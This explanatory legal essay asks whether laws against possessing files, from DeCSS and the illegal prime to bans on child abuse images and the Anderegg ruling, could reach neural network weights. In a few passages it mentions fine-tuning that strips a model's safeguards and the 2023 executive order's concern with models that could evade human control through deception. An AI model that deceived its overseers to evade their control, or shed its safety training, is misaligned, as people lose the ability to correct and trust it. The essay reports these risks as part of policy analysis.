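# Laws That Ban Possessing Digital Files, and Whether They Could Cover Neural Network Weights

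## What it means to ban possession of a file, and what a weights file is

Most computer crime law concerns what people do with a machine, such as breaking into a network, emptying someone's bank account or selling stolen card numbers. A smaller set of laws concerns files themselves. In the United States, a person can go to prison for knowingly keeping sexual images of children, even without having made the images or shown them to anyone. Other laws cover state secrets, software that defeats copy protection, and designs for 3D-printed guns. In 2026, Britain made it an offence to possess certain AI image generators. Could a law also make it a crime to possess a file that holds a neural network, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT?

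Possessing a file is one of five acts that a law might ban, and legislatures treat the five very differently. Possessing a file means keeping it under one's control, on a laptop or a rented server. Copying it means making a second one. Publishing it means putting it where anyone can get it. Exporting it means sending it to another country, though American law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Using it means opening or running it for some purpose.

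A possession offence intrudes most on private life, because a person commits the crime just by having the file, even if they never open it. Legislatures often choose a narrower ban. American law, for instance, punishes people who supply software that cracks DVDs but allows people to possess it, which is called a trafficking ban.

Copying, possessing, publishing and exporting are easy to tell apart when the contraband is physical, but they can overlap when it is a file. Downloading a file both makes a copy and begins possession. Posting it on a public website publishes it and arguably exports it too, since people abroad can download it. Use and possession of an AI model, however, are easy to distinguish. People who type questions into a company's chatbot use a model that never leaves the company's computers, while a collector who keeps a downloaded model on a drive in a drawer possesses it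 without using it. A ban on possession alone would cover the collector but not the chatbot's users.

### Every file is a number

A computer stores a file as a sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. In a text file that contains only the word "Hi", the standard character table assigns 72 to "H" and 105 to "i". Multiplying the first byte by 256 and adding the second gives a single integer, 72 × 256 + 105 = 18,537. Programmers usually write bytes in base 16, which makes this file 0x4869 (the "0x" marks the base). The same procedure turns a song or a photograph into a much longer integer. Recovering the file from its integer also requires knowing the file's length, because extra zero bytes at the front would leave the integer unchanged.

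A law against having a file is literally a law against having a number. Critics of such laws point out that this sounds absurd, but the same objection would apply to laws against possessing images of child abuse, which are integers too. The laws apply only to people who hold the number as a file, in a form that some program can turn back into a picture or a tool, and a person usually has to know what the file is to be guilty.

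The same number can mean different things depending on how a program reads it. If a program reads 0x4869 as a 16-bit fraction in a common format, high byte first, it gets 8.8203125, which could be a setting inside a neural network. The same content can also be stored as many different numbers. Flipping the last bit of the file turns 18,537 into 18,536, which spells "Hh". Anyone would notice that change in a two-letter text, but nobody would notice a one-bit change like it in a holiday photograph. Compressing or encrypting a file changes almost every digit without losing any of the content. A law that names one exact number is therefore easy to evade, and a law that covers all the variants needs some other way to describe them.

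### What the weights are

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. In a typical step, the program multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the second weight were −0.4, the total would be −0.2, and the step would pass on zero. A language model does billions of these sums and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text.

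*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output in response to inputs. Training starts with more or less random weights, runs examples through the network, adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting file does nothing without a program that lays out the calculation and feeds the weights into it. Developers who release a model's weights, making it an "open-weight model", often withhold other parts of their work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

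A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Each bit is worth about 0.301 decimal digits (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so the whole file is an integer of about 337 billion digits. Printed at 3,000 digits to a page, it would fill about 112 million pages. Moonshot AI's product site, Kimi, lists the company's larger Kimi K3 model at 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each.

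Anyone with the file can copy it perfectly and, with enough computing power, run it on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data so that it behaves differently. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch. NTIA points out that a hostile user can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and then give the altered version to everybody else. Some other changes need no new data. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 140-gigabyte file to about 35 gigabytes. The smaller file is a different integer, but it is the same model for most purposes, usually with a modest loss of quality.

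A person can't tell what a model does by reading its weights file. The file is gibberish in a text editor, and printed as decimals it is billions of small, unlabeled numbers. Researchers can work out, with effort, what some groups of weights do, but in practice people learn what a model is capable of by running and testing it. A police officer who has seized a hard drive with weights on it would therefore find it much harder to tell what the file contains than an officer who has found a photograph.

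The developer also cannot recall a released file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are released, websites can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

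This became a practical matter in 2026 because of what downloadable models could do. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, but a model three months behind the frontier is now capable. Mozilla judged in September that open models perform as well as closed ones on tasks of under eight hours. Barry measured a longer lag in hacking, of six to seven months, for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Over the summer, amid a fight over the release of Kimi K3, Washington considered a ban and decided against it. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful".

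### Four questions for any ban on files

Whether an existing ban is a useful precedent for weights depends on what identifies the forbidden file, which of the five acts the law bans, what the holder must know, and what harm justifies the ban.

A law can identify a file by its exact bytes, which software checks by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. It can also identify a file by its content, as when a jury looks at a picture and decides what it shows, or by its function, meaning what the file does when a computer runs it. A law can also use the file's origin, as when a memo is secret because a government office classified it, even if its contents are mundane.

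Defining banned weights by their exact bytes would work poorly, since rounding the weights slightly changes the file's fingerprint. Defining them by content is not much better, because a person looking at the weights sees only numbers. Defining them by function seems more promising. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, did this for reporting duties. Its definition, which NTIA reproduces, covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. It also covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Including these models makes sense technically because fine-tuning is cheap, but it would be awkward in a criminal law, because a file's legal status would depend on what somebody else could turn it into.

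A precedent's scope is limited by the act it concerns. A court decision that lets the government punish a publisher or an exporter is weaker support for punishing someone who only keeps a file.

Knowledge matters because people often end up with files they never chose to have. Browsers save images in the background, and a downloaded archive can contain files its label doesn't mention. A possession offence with no knowledge requirement would also cover people who were merely careless or unlucky. This problem is harder with weights. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. If a law defined the banned file by what it does, such a user could commit an offence and have no way of noticing.

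These files do harm in different ways. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a real child, a leaked war plan does damage through the information it gives the enemy, and a hacking program hurts nobody until someone decides to use it. The usual case for restricting weights looks most like the case for restricting hacking programs. But the 2023 definition also included models that could evade human control through deception, and the danger from those models would not require any bad intent by the holder.

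### The constitutional tests

In the United States, any ban on files must also comply with the First Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts can strike down a statute that violates it, a power British courts do not have over an Act of Parliament. "Speech" includes films, photographs, video games and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, sets out how a court typically proceeds. The judge first asks whether the law regulates speech or only conduct that expresses nothing. If it regulates speech, the judge asks whether the Constitution protects that type of speech and, if so, whether the law targets what the speech communicates. The answers determine which test the law has to pass.

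The Supreme Court restated the tests in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. A law that targets protected speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest.

Intermediate scrutiny is milder and applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally or without regard to its content. Such a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts also use a version of this test when a single act mixes speech with something else, which matters for software because a programmer can read it and a machine can run it.

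The Supreme Court lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, and speech integral to criminal conduct among the kinds of speech that get almost no protection. Child pornography is another. To defend a law that restricts only unprotected speech, the government needs only a conceivable rational reason, a standard called rational-basis review. Laws on purely non-expressive conduct are usually just as easy to defend.

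Whether a law survives can depend heavily on which test a court applies. Three courts reviewed the same Texas law under three different tests. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

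Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid expression in advance or require permission first. The suspicion goes back to the licensing of printers in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England. A possession offence punishes people afterwards, following a trial, so it is not a prior restraint in this sense. A rule that developers must get a licence before they post weights online might well be one, if weights count as speech. Courts might still allow it, because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, they accept some licensing for purposes unrelated to suppressing speech, such as health and safety.

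A ban can also fail because it is loosely drafted. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty because its wording also covered ordinary hunting videos, a defect called overbreadth. In 1971 it struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime to gather on the pavement and annoy passers-by. People are annoyed by different things, so nobody could tell what the ordinance required, a defect called vagueness. A criminal law that depended on what a model could "easily" become would be open to the same objection.

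## Prohibited numbers: DVD decryption code, illegal primes and the AACS key

The best-known "illegal numbers" come from fights over copy protection. Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and only licensed players held the keys to decrypt them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) that in late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player to work out the encryption method and the keys. They used these to make DeCSS, a small Windows program that copied films from DVDs in unencrypted form. Johansen put it on the web, and by the following summer hundreds of sites claimed to offer it.

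### A ban on supply

One of those sites belonged to the hacker magazine *2600*. Eight studios sued the magazine's company and its editor, Eric Corley, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids people to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for instance by decrypting a film without the owner's permission. A separate clause makes it unlawful to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" technology that is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention.

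The law's list of verbs does not include "possess", so it is a trafficking ban, and people who describe DeCSS as illegal to possess are overstating it. A lawyer could argue that downloading the program from a Norwegian website "imports" it, or that writing one's own version "manufactures" it, but neither verb covers keeping the copy afterwards.

The statute treats suppliers more harshly than users. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the ban on circumvention if the ban hinders lawful uses of some class of works. The exemption does not protect anyone who supplies the tools. A user can therefore have a legal right to crack a disc even though nobody may lawfully offer the public a program for doing it.

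Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. Corley's side argued that programmers had written DeCSS to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that allegedly had no licensed player. Kaplan doubted that this was the real purpose and held that the purpose made no difference: "The offering or provision of the program is the prohibited conduct." He compared posting DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, which forces the bank to change the lock even if nobody opens the vault.

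Kaplan's final judgment (2000) barred the defendants from posting DeCSS, supplying it in any other way, or knowingly linking to copies in order to spread it. It did not order them to delete their own copies. It defined DeCSS by function, as "any computer program, file or device that may be used to decrypt" DVDs and that allows copying, so that nobody could evade the order by changing a few bytes. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech objection and upheld the order.

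Prosecutors in Johansen's home country, Norway, charged him over DeCSS, but a court in Oslo acquitted him in January 2003 and an appeals court unanimously upheld the acquittal that December, according to *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (Eaton-Salners, 2004).

### Turning the program into a prime

Phil Carmody, a prime-number hobbyist living near Helsinki, wanted to put DeCSS somewhere it would be hard to suppress legally. The website PrimePages keeps a public archive of record-breaking primes, and it would have a good mathematical reason to publish a prime containing DeCSS if the prime were big enough. *Illegal Prime Number?* (Carmody, 2001) explains how he found one.

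Carmody began by compressing a version of the program's source code with a standard tool called gzip. The result was 580 bytes long and can be read as a single integer, *k*, with 1,396 digits. There was no reason to expect *k* to be prime, and changing its digits would have corrupted the program. But a gzip file marks where the compressed data end, and the decompressor ignores anything after that point, so he could add bytes to the end without affecting the program.

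Appending a byte multiplies the number by 256 and adds the byte's value. If "Hi" is 18,537, then "Hi!" is 18,537 × 256 + 33 = 4,745,505. Appending one byte to the compressed program gave Carmody 256 candidates, all of which would unzip to the same source code, and appending two bytes gave him 65,536.

Primes thin out slowly as numbers grow. Near a large number N, about one integer in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of 1,401 digits, ln N is about 1,401 × 2.3026, so roughly one integer in 3,226 is prime. With one spare byte, Carmody should have expected 256 ÷ 3,226, or about 0.08 primes, which amounts to a one-in-thirteen chance of finding any. He tried that first and found nothing. With two spare bytes the expected number is 65,536 ÷ 3,226, or about 20. (Carmody himself gives the odds as about 1 in 1,600, because he skipped the even numbers.)

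PrimePages' *illegal prime* gives the number he chose as *k* × 256² + 2,083. Since 2,083 is 8 × 256 + 35, the two extra bytes are 8 and 35.

Carmody's software first divided each candidate by small primes to eliminate obvious non-primes. It then ran a "probable prime" test, which takes seconds and is very rarely wrong. To give PrimePages certainty, Carmody also ran a much slower program that uses elliptic curves to prove a number is prime. For numbers of more than 2,000 digits, this could take many days.

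The 1,401-digit prime was too small for the archive, so Carmody padded the compressed file with 210 zero bytes and a final byte of 99, which made a prime of 1,905 digits. At the time it was the tenth-largest number proved prime by the elliptic-curve method, so it qualified for the archive on size alone.

Neither number would unlock a DVD by itself. The source code in the smaller one lacked the program's lookup tables, according to PrimePages' *48565...29443 (1401-digits)*, so a user would have had to unzip it, add the tables and compile the result. In September 2001, Carmody removed most of that work with a prime whose bytes are a working Linux program. In *executable DeCSS prime*, a message to a mailing list about the DVD litigation, Craig (2001) traces this program to a very short decryption program by Charles Hannum.

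The law firm Pinsent Masons asked whether a number could be a "program, file or device" within the court's definition. The executable prime stored on a disk is plainly a file that someone could use to decrypt a DVD. The digits printed in a book are a harder case. But Kaplan's order bound only the defendants and people acting with them, so it did not apply to a hobbyist in Finland. According to the blog post *Code in prime numbers*, the prime was never the subject of its own court case.

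### The AACS key

The next dispute was over a much shorter number, one of the keys to the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), a newer scheme used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. In February 2007 a member of an online forum found the key by watching his own computer's memory while a disc played. The key was 128 bits long (16 bytes, or 38 decimal digits) and helped to decrypt any disc then on sale.

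In April the body that licenses AACS began sending letters to websites that had published the key, accusing them of "providing and offering to the public" a circumvention technology. So even the licensing body was complaining about supply rather than possession, although people often describe the key as a number that was illegal to have.

On 1 May the news site Digg received a letter and started deleting posts containing the key. Its users responded by filling the front page with it, and within a day Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting it and "deal with whatever the consequences might be". By the end of that week a Google search returned almost 700,000 pages containing the number. People sang it and tattooed it on themselves, and one writer designed a flag of coloured stripes whose colour codes made up most of it.

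Digg was not sued, and apparently nobody faced charges for finding or publishing the key. No court decided whether a bare key counts as "technology" under section 1201. The licensing body had more success making new discs that required a different key than it had sending letters, but someone posted the new key on a blog on 23 May, just as the first discs to use it were reaching the shops.

Sony went further in 2011, suing George Hotz and members of a group called fail0verflow for breaking the PlayStation 3's security and publishing its keys. Sony also threatened to sue anyone else who distributed the keys. Hotz settled that April, so this case produced no ruling on the status of a key either.

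### Trade secrets and the man who reposted

The owners of CSS also used trade secret law. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the system, sued Andrew Bunner and other people who had posted DeCSS, arguing that the program contained its secrets. Bunner, a part-time Linux user, had read about the program on a technology forum and thought other Linux users would find it useful.

Trade-secret law can apply at an earlier stage than the DMCA. In California, a person can be liable for merely acquiring a secret if they know or should know that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft or bribery. That is close to a ban on knowing possession, although it works through private lawsuits rather than prosecutions. It applies only if the information is still secret.

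Bunner won because of that limit. A trial judge had ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that the order did not violate free speech if the trade-secret claim was sound, and it sent the case back for a lower court to check the claim. In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program. Hundreds of websites had the program by the time the association sued. People were handing out copies at the courthouse and wearing the code on T-shirts.

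The association argued that Bunner should lose anyway because he knew or should have known about the program's improper origins. The judges disagreed, reasoning that once a leak makes the news, almost everybody who hears the information also hears that it may have been stolen. On the association's theory, an ordinary member of the public could be liable for telling a friend. The original thief can still owe damages after the secret is out, but the judges were uneasy that an anonymous leaker could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to sue. They also stressed that they were ruling on a temporary order, with little evidence in the record.

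### Can a number be illegal?

Carmody thought that source code was pure information and could not "intrinsically be illegal". He found his prime because he wanted a copy of the code in a form that nobody could sensibly call illegal. Every file is a number, and the argument is that numbers exist whether or not anybody writes them down, so no legislature can abolish one.

That is true, but it doesn't make a law against a file senseless. Kaplan's order barred certain people from handing out copies of a file that unlocks DVDs. It did not outlaw an integer, and obeying it did not require anyone to abolish one.

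The computer scientist Matthew Skala gives a fuller reply in *What Colour are your bits?* (2004). He uses "Colour" for the facts about a file that matter to lawyers but can't be read from its bits, such as who made it and what they copied it from. Suppose two people publish the same four-word sentence, which one thought of independently and the other pasted from someone else's article. Only the second has to worry about plagiarism, even though the bits are identical.

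Skala was mainly arguing against Monolith, a program meant to remove the copyright from a file. It combined the file with a public one using "exclusive or", which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Combining "H" (01001000) with "i" (01101001) gives 00100001, an exclamation mark, and combining that with "i" again gives back "H". Monolith's designers reasoned that the scrambled file was just noise, so nobody could own it, and that anything made from noise and a public file must also be free of copyright. Skala answers that the scrambled file was made from the copyrighted one, and that lawyers treat this origin as decisive even though rolling dice could have produced the same bits.

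The same reply applies to the prime. Carmody got his number by adding two bytes to the end of the compressed DeCSS source. The AACS key is short enough to memorise, but it is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit numbers, so anyone who had it had almost certainly copied it. Skala points out that computer scientists already think this way about randomness. Whether the number 2 is random depends on how someone produced it, so nobody can tell by looking at it.

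Origin matters a great deal in copyright and trade-secret law, where a person who works something out independently is usually not liable, but Section 1201 is mainly concerned with what a tool is for. Someone who wrote a DVD decryption program from scratch, without ever seeing DeCSS, would break the law by supplying it, just as Corley did. In 2009 hobbyists factored large numbers to work out the keys that Texas Instruments used to sign its calculators' software. The company sent DMCA threats even though nobody had leaked the keys to them.

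Skala's essay also suggests that such a law is hard to enforce, because computers can't detect Colour. Programmers can attach a label recording where a file came from, but the label is only more bits, and anyone who receives the file can remove it.

The slogan is stronger as a practical objection, especially for short numbers. Suppressing 16 bytes that fit on a flag is hopeless, and suppressing DeCSS, which *Wired* and MIT's *Technology Review* both printed in some form, was not much easier. A 140-gigabyte file of model weights, by contrast, is nearly nine billion times as long as the AACS key, far too long to sing or print on a flag. People can still share it, but only by deliberately transferring a very large file.

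### From DVDs to weights

A developer charged with distributing a banned model would therefore gain nothing by pointing out that the model is an integer. But these cases would give a government no example to follow if it wanted to ban *possession* of weights. Corley lost because he offered DeCSS to the public, and the AACS letters were sent over the same kind of conduct.

Section 1201 would also be an awkward template for a ban on supplying weights. Its tests suit single-purpose tools like DeCSS. A large language model may be able to help someone break copy protection or write malware, but its developer didn't design it primarily for that, and it has plenty of other commercial uses. Supplying it would therefore be legal under the statute's tests unless the supplier marketed it for the forbidden purpose. A law in this form would ban supplying a model fine-tuned and advertised for hacking,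 but allow a more capable general-purpose one.

Trade-secret law comes closest to penalising a person for having the file. If thieves took a model's weights from a company's own servers, a buyer who knew about the theft could be liable without running the model. The company would have to bring the claim, though, and the claim would depend on the weights staying secret. If the stolen file spread as widely as DeCSS did, the reasoning in *Bunner* suggests that a court would not stop strangers from reposting it. If a developer had published the weights itself, there would be no secret to protect.

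## Abuse images: the possession ban that American courts upheld

The law on sexual images of children, which American statutes call "child pornography", punishes people for merely having a file. The Supreme Court approved this kind of ban in 1990, as an exception to a right it had recognised in 1969.

### Obscene films at home

Police in Georgia suspected Robert Stanley of illegal bookmaking and searched his house. They found three reels of film, watched them on Stanley's projector and arrested him for possessing obscene matter, a felony that carried one to five years in prison.

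Obscenity is a narrower category than pornography. Under the test the Supreme Court has used since 1973, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so states can punish people who sell it.

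In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a conviction for possessing obscene films, though three justices did so only because they thought the police had seized the films unlawfully. Georgia argued that obscene films corrupt the viewer's mind and may lead to crime, and that a ban on distribution would not work without a ban on possession. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, rejected these arguments. He reasoned that what people read or watch alone at home is their own affair, and that the Constitution does not give government "the power to control men's minds". But he added in a footnote that "compelling reasons may exist" for banning possession of other printed, filmed or recorded material.

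### The exception for images of real children

Paul Ferber, a New York bookshop owner, sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys. New York banned the sale of sexual films of children under 16 whether or not they were obscene, and the state's highest court held that the ban went too far. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

Justice Byron White gave five reasons. States have an interest "of surpassing importance" in preventing the sexual exploitation of children. The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them worsens the harm to the child. Selling them gives producers a financial motive to commit more abuse, which is illegal nationwide. Their value as speech is tiny at best. Finally, treating them as unprotected was consistent with the Court's earlier decisions about other kinds of speech.

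The ruling created a category of unprotected speech separate from obscenity. A film with artistic merit can fall into it, because the Court was concerned with what happened to the child during filming. But Ferber was a seller, so the case did not decide whether a state could punish someone for keeping a film at home.

That question reached the Court after police in Columbus, Ohio, found four photographs in Clyde Osborne's home. A court sentenced Osborne to six months in prison, and he appealed, relying on *Stanley*. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld the possession ban by six votes to three. Marshall, who had written *Stanley*, dissented.

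White, again writing for the majority, said that Georgia had wanted to protect Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio wanted to protect children. Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing possessors would reduce demand and therefore production. Ohio said the trade had gone underground since *Ferber*, so prosecuting producers and sellers was no longer enough. Nineteen states had already banned possession. White added that a possession ban encourages people to destroy the images, which harm the children in them for as long as they exist. He also cited evidence that abusers show the images to other children in order to seduce them.

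*Ferber* had required some guilty state of mind, and the Court accepted the Ohio courts' reading of the state's law as requiring at least recklessness. It did not hold that a state can ban possession without regard to knowledge. Osborne won a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury about another limit the Ohio courts had placed on the law, which excluded innocent pictures of naked children.

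### Images made without children

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved in making it. The Free Speech Coalition, an adult-entertainment trade group, sued. On 16 April 2002 the Supreme Court held the extension unconstitutional in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Child Pornography*. The vote was six to three.

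The Court reasoned that *Ferber* and *Osborne* rested on harm to real children, and that these images involved none. Nor did the 1996 law limit itself to obscene images. The government had four other arguments, which the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) sets out in detail:

- **Abusers could use the images to seduce children.** The Court answered that the government can't keep material from adults because it might reach a child.
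- **The images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse.** The Court found only a "remote" connection and said that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban.
- **A ban would help to eliminate the market for real abuse images.** The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer image sold just as well.
- **Prosecutors can't always tell real images from artificial ones.** The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

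Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that the last argument might become stronger as technology improved. The ruling left in place a separate ban on altering photographs of identifiable children, which the trade group had not challenged.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers *obscene* images of minors, whether or not the minors exist. The law put two lines of cases into conflict because it banned possessing obscene material that might not involve a real child. *Stanley* protected people who kept obscene material at home, while *Osborne* allowed a possession ban to protect real children.

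### Anderegg and the 2026 rulings

The conflict reached court in a case about AI-generated images. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, and with sending some to a boy under sixteen. They say he made the images with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator. The government concedes that the images show no real child.

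In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) that *Stanley* does not cover production. Prosecutors can therefore still charge a person with producing such images at home, even if they can't charge that person with possessing them.

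The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop and the software had crossed state or national borders, but the judges answered that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. It also argued that *Stanley* covers only images of adults, but the judges read it as a decision about the home, whatever the films showed. The government's remaining arguments were essentially those that had failed in 2002, and it brought no new evidence for them. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 ruling to today's image generators, but said that only the Supreme Court could change that ruling.

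Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers want such images for training, demand for artificial images could increase demand for real ones, the concern that persuaded the Court in *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, and the judges lacked enough evidence to decide it. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

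The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) describes *United States v. Yener*, a Florida case decided that January. The judge followed the trial court's reasoning in *Anderegg* but let the possession charge stand because the authorities had found the defendant's devices on his person at a diner and in a storage unit. The judge held that *Stanley* protects the home, not private possession in general. On that view, files on a laptop could lose their protection when the owner takes it to a café, and files on a rented server might never be protected.

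Later Supreme Court decisions held that the right to possess obscene films at home does not include a right to buy them, carry them across state lines or import them for private use. Prosecutors did not charge Stanley with acquiring the films that police found in his house. A downloaded file reaches the home through interstate commerce, so a law could punish the download without banning possession. Most people get model weights by downloading them, so such a law would achieve much of what a possession ban would.

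Congress has so far concentrated on penalties. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would extend sex-offender registration and other consequences to offences under section 1466A. The House had not voted on it as of August 2026. At least thirty states had amended their laws to cover AI-generated images by July 2026, according to the same survey. Defendants charged under those laws with keeping wholly artificial images at home can now cite *Anderegg*, although the decision does not bind state courts.

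### Are weights a "visual depiction"?

Prosecutors did not charge Anderegg with possessing Stable Diffusion itself. They planned to mention his download of it only to prove a link to interstate commerce. Could they have charged him with possessing the model under the existing law on images?

The federal bans apply to a "visual depiction", which the U.S. Code defines to include stored data "which is capable of conversion into a visual image". Until September 1996, the definition mentioned only undeveloped film and videotape. In *United States v. Hockings* (1997) and a 1999 Eighth Circuit case, defendants argued unsuccessfully that the older wording did not cover computer files. Undeveloped film is a helpful comparison for computer files because it also shows no image until someone processes it.

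Read literally, the newer wording seems to cover an image generator, because the generator's weights are data on a disk that a program can use to produce pictures. But a photograph file contains everything that distinguishes its picture from others, and a viewing program displays the same picture every time. A typical image generator combines the weights with a written description and a pattern of random noise. If the program picks the noise using a 32-bit number, a single description has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible starting points. The weights alone do not determine which picture comes out, so it is hard to say what the weights file depicts.

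A prosecutor could reply that an encrypted photograph needs a password just as a model needs a prompt. But the password only unlocks a picture that already exists, while the prompt helps decide what the picture will show.

The definition needs some limit on what a user can add, or it would cover every file. The "exclusive or" operation that Monolith used can turn a soup recipe into any picture file of the same length, if the user also has a file made by combining the two. The recipe is "capable of conversion" into the picture only because that second file supplies what is missing. A sensible court would therefore ask whether the picture's content comes from the file itself. Ordinary weights would probably fail that test, although a model that had memorised a training image might pass it for that image.

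The rest of the statute is also written for files whose contents people can view. *18 U.S.C. § 2256* covers images made using a real minor, images altered to show an identifiable minor, and computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Whether an image is indistinguishable depends on what an ordinary person viewing it would conclude, and an ordinary person viewing a weights file would see numbers.

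Another problem is that a person must possess the depiction "knowingly". In 1994 the Supreme Court read that word, in a closely related section, to require knowledge both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. Someone who downloads a general image generator knows that they have the generator, but they would usually not know if it had memorised an illegal image.

The law offers little help to people who find such images by accident. *18 USC 1466A* provides a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either destroyed them or reported them to the police and gave the police access to them. Counting images makes no sense for a weights file, which may contain none but be able to produce millions.

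Federal law also does not exempt researchers, as the National Association of Attorneys General notes. A developer who tests whether a model will produce abuse images risks committing a crime if it does. But the Ohio law in *Osborne* had exceptions for doctors, scientists and others with a proper purpose. A ban on dangerous weights would need similar exceptions, because people have to run a model to find out what it can do.

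Some legislatures have created new offences for the technology. Wyoming bans developing AI systems specifically to produce abuse images, and Texas bans using a child's image with intent to train a system for that purpose. Both laws punish people who build these systems, but Britain has gone further and banned possessing them.

### Could weights borrow the reasoning of Osborne?

Congress could ban possession of certain weights. If courts treated weights as speech, the government would probably cite *Osborne* and would have to show that the reasoning in that case also applies to weights.

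The argument that producing the images harms children does not apply to most models. Training a language model doesn't require anyone to abuse a child, and it is generally legal. The exception is a model trained on real abuse images, but that abuse happened before the training, so the government would have to show that the developer's demand for images encouraged more abuse or that using the images harmed the victims again. Neither argument would justify banning possession of a model that is dangerous because it can write malware or help to make weapons.

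The argument that circulation continues the harm is also hard to apply to weights. A child in an abuse photograph suffers from knowing that strangers have it. Most weights files don't record any particular person, so a stranger who has one doesn't intrude on anybody in that way. The argument would be stronger for a model that could reproduce real abuse images, or one built to make sexual images of a particular child.

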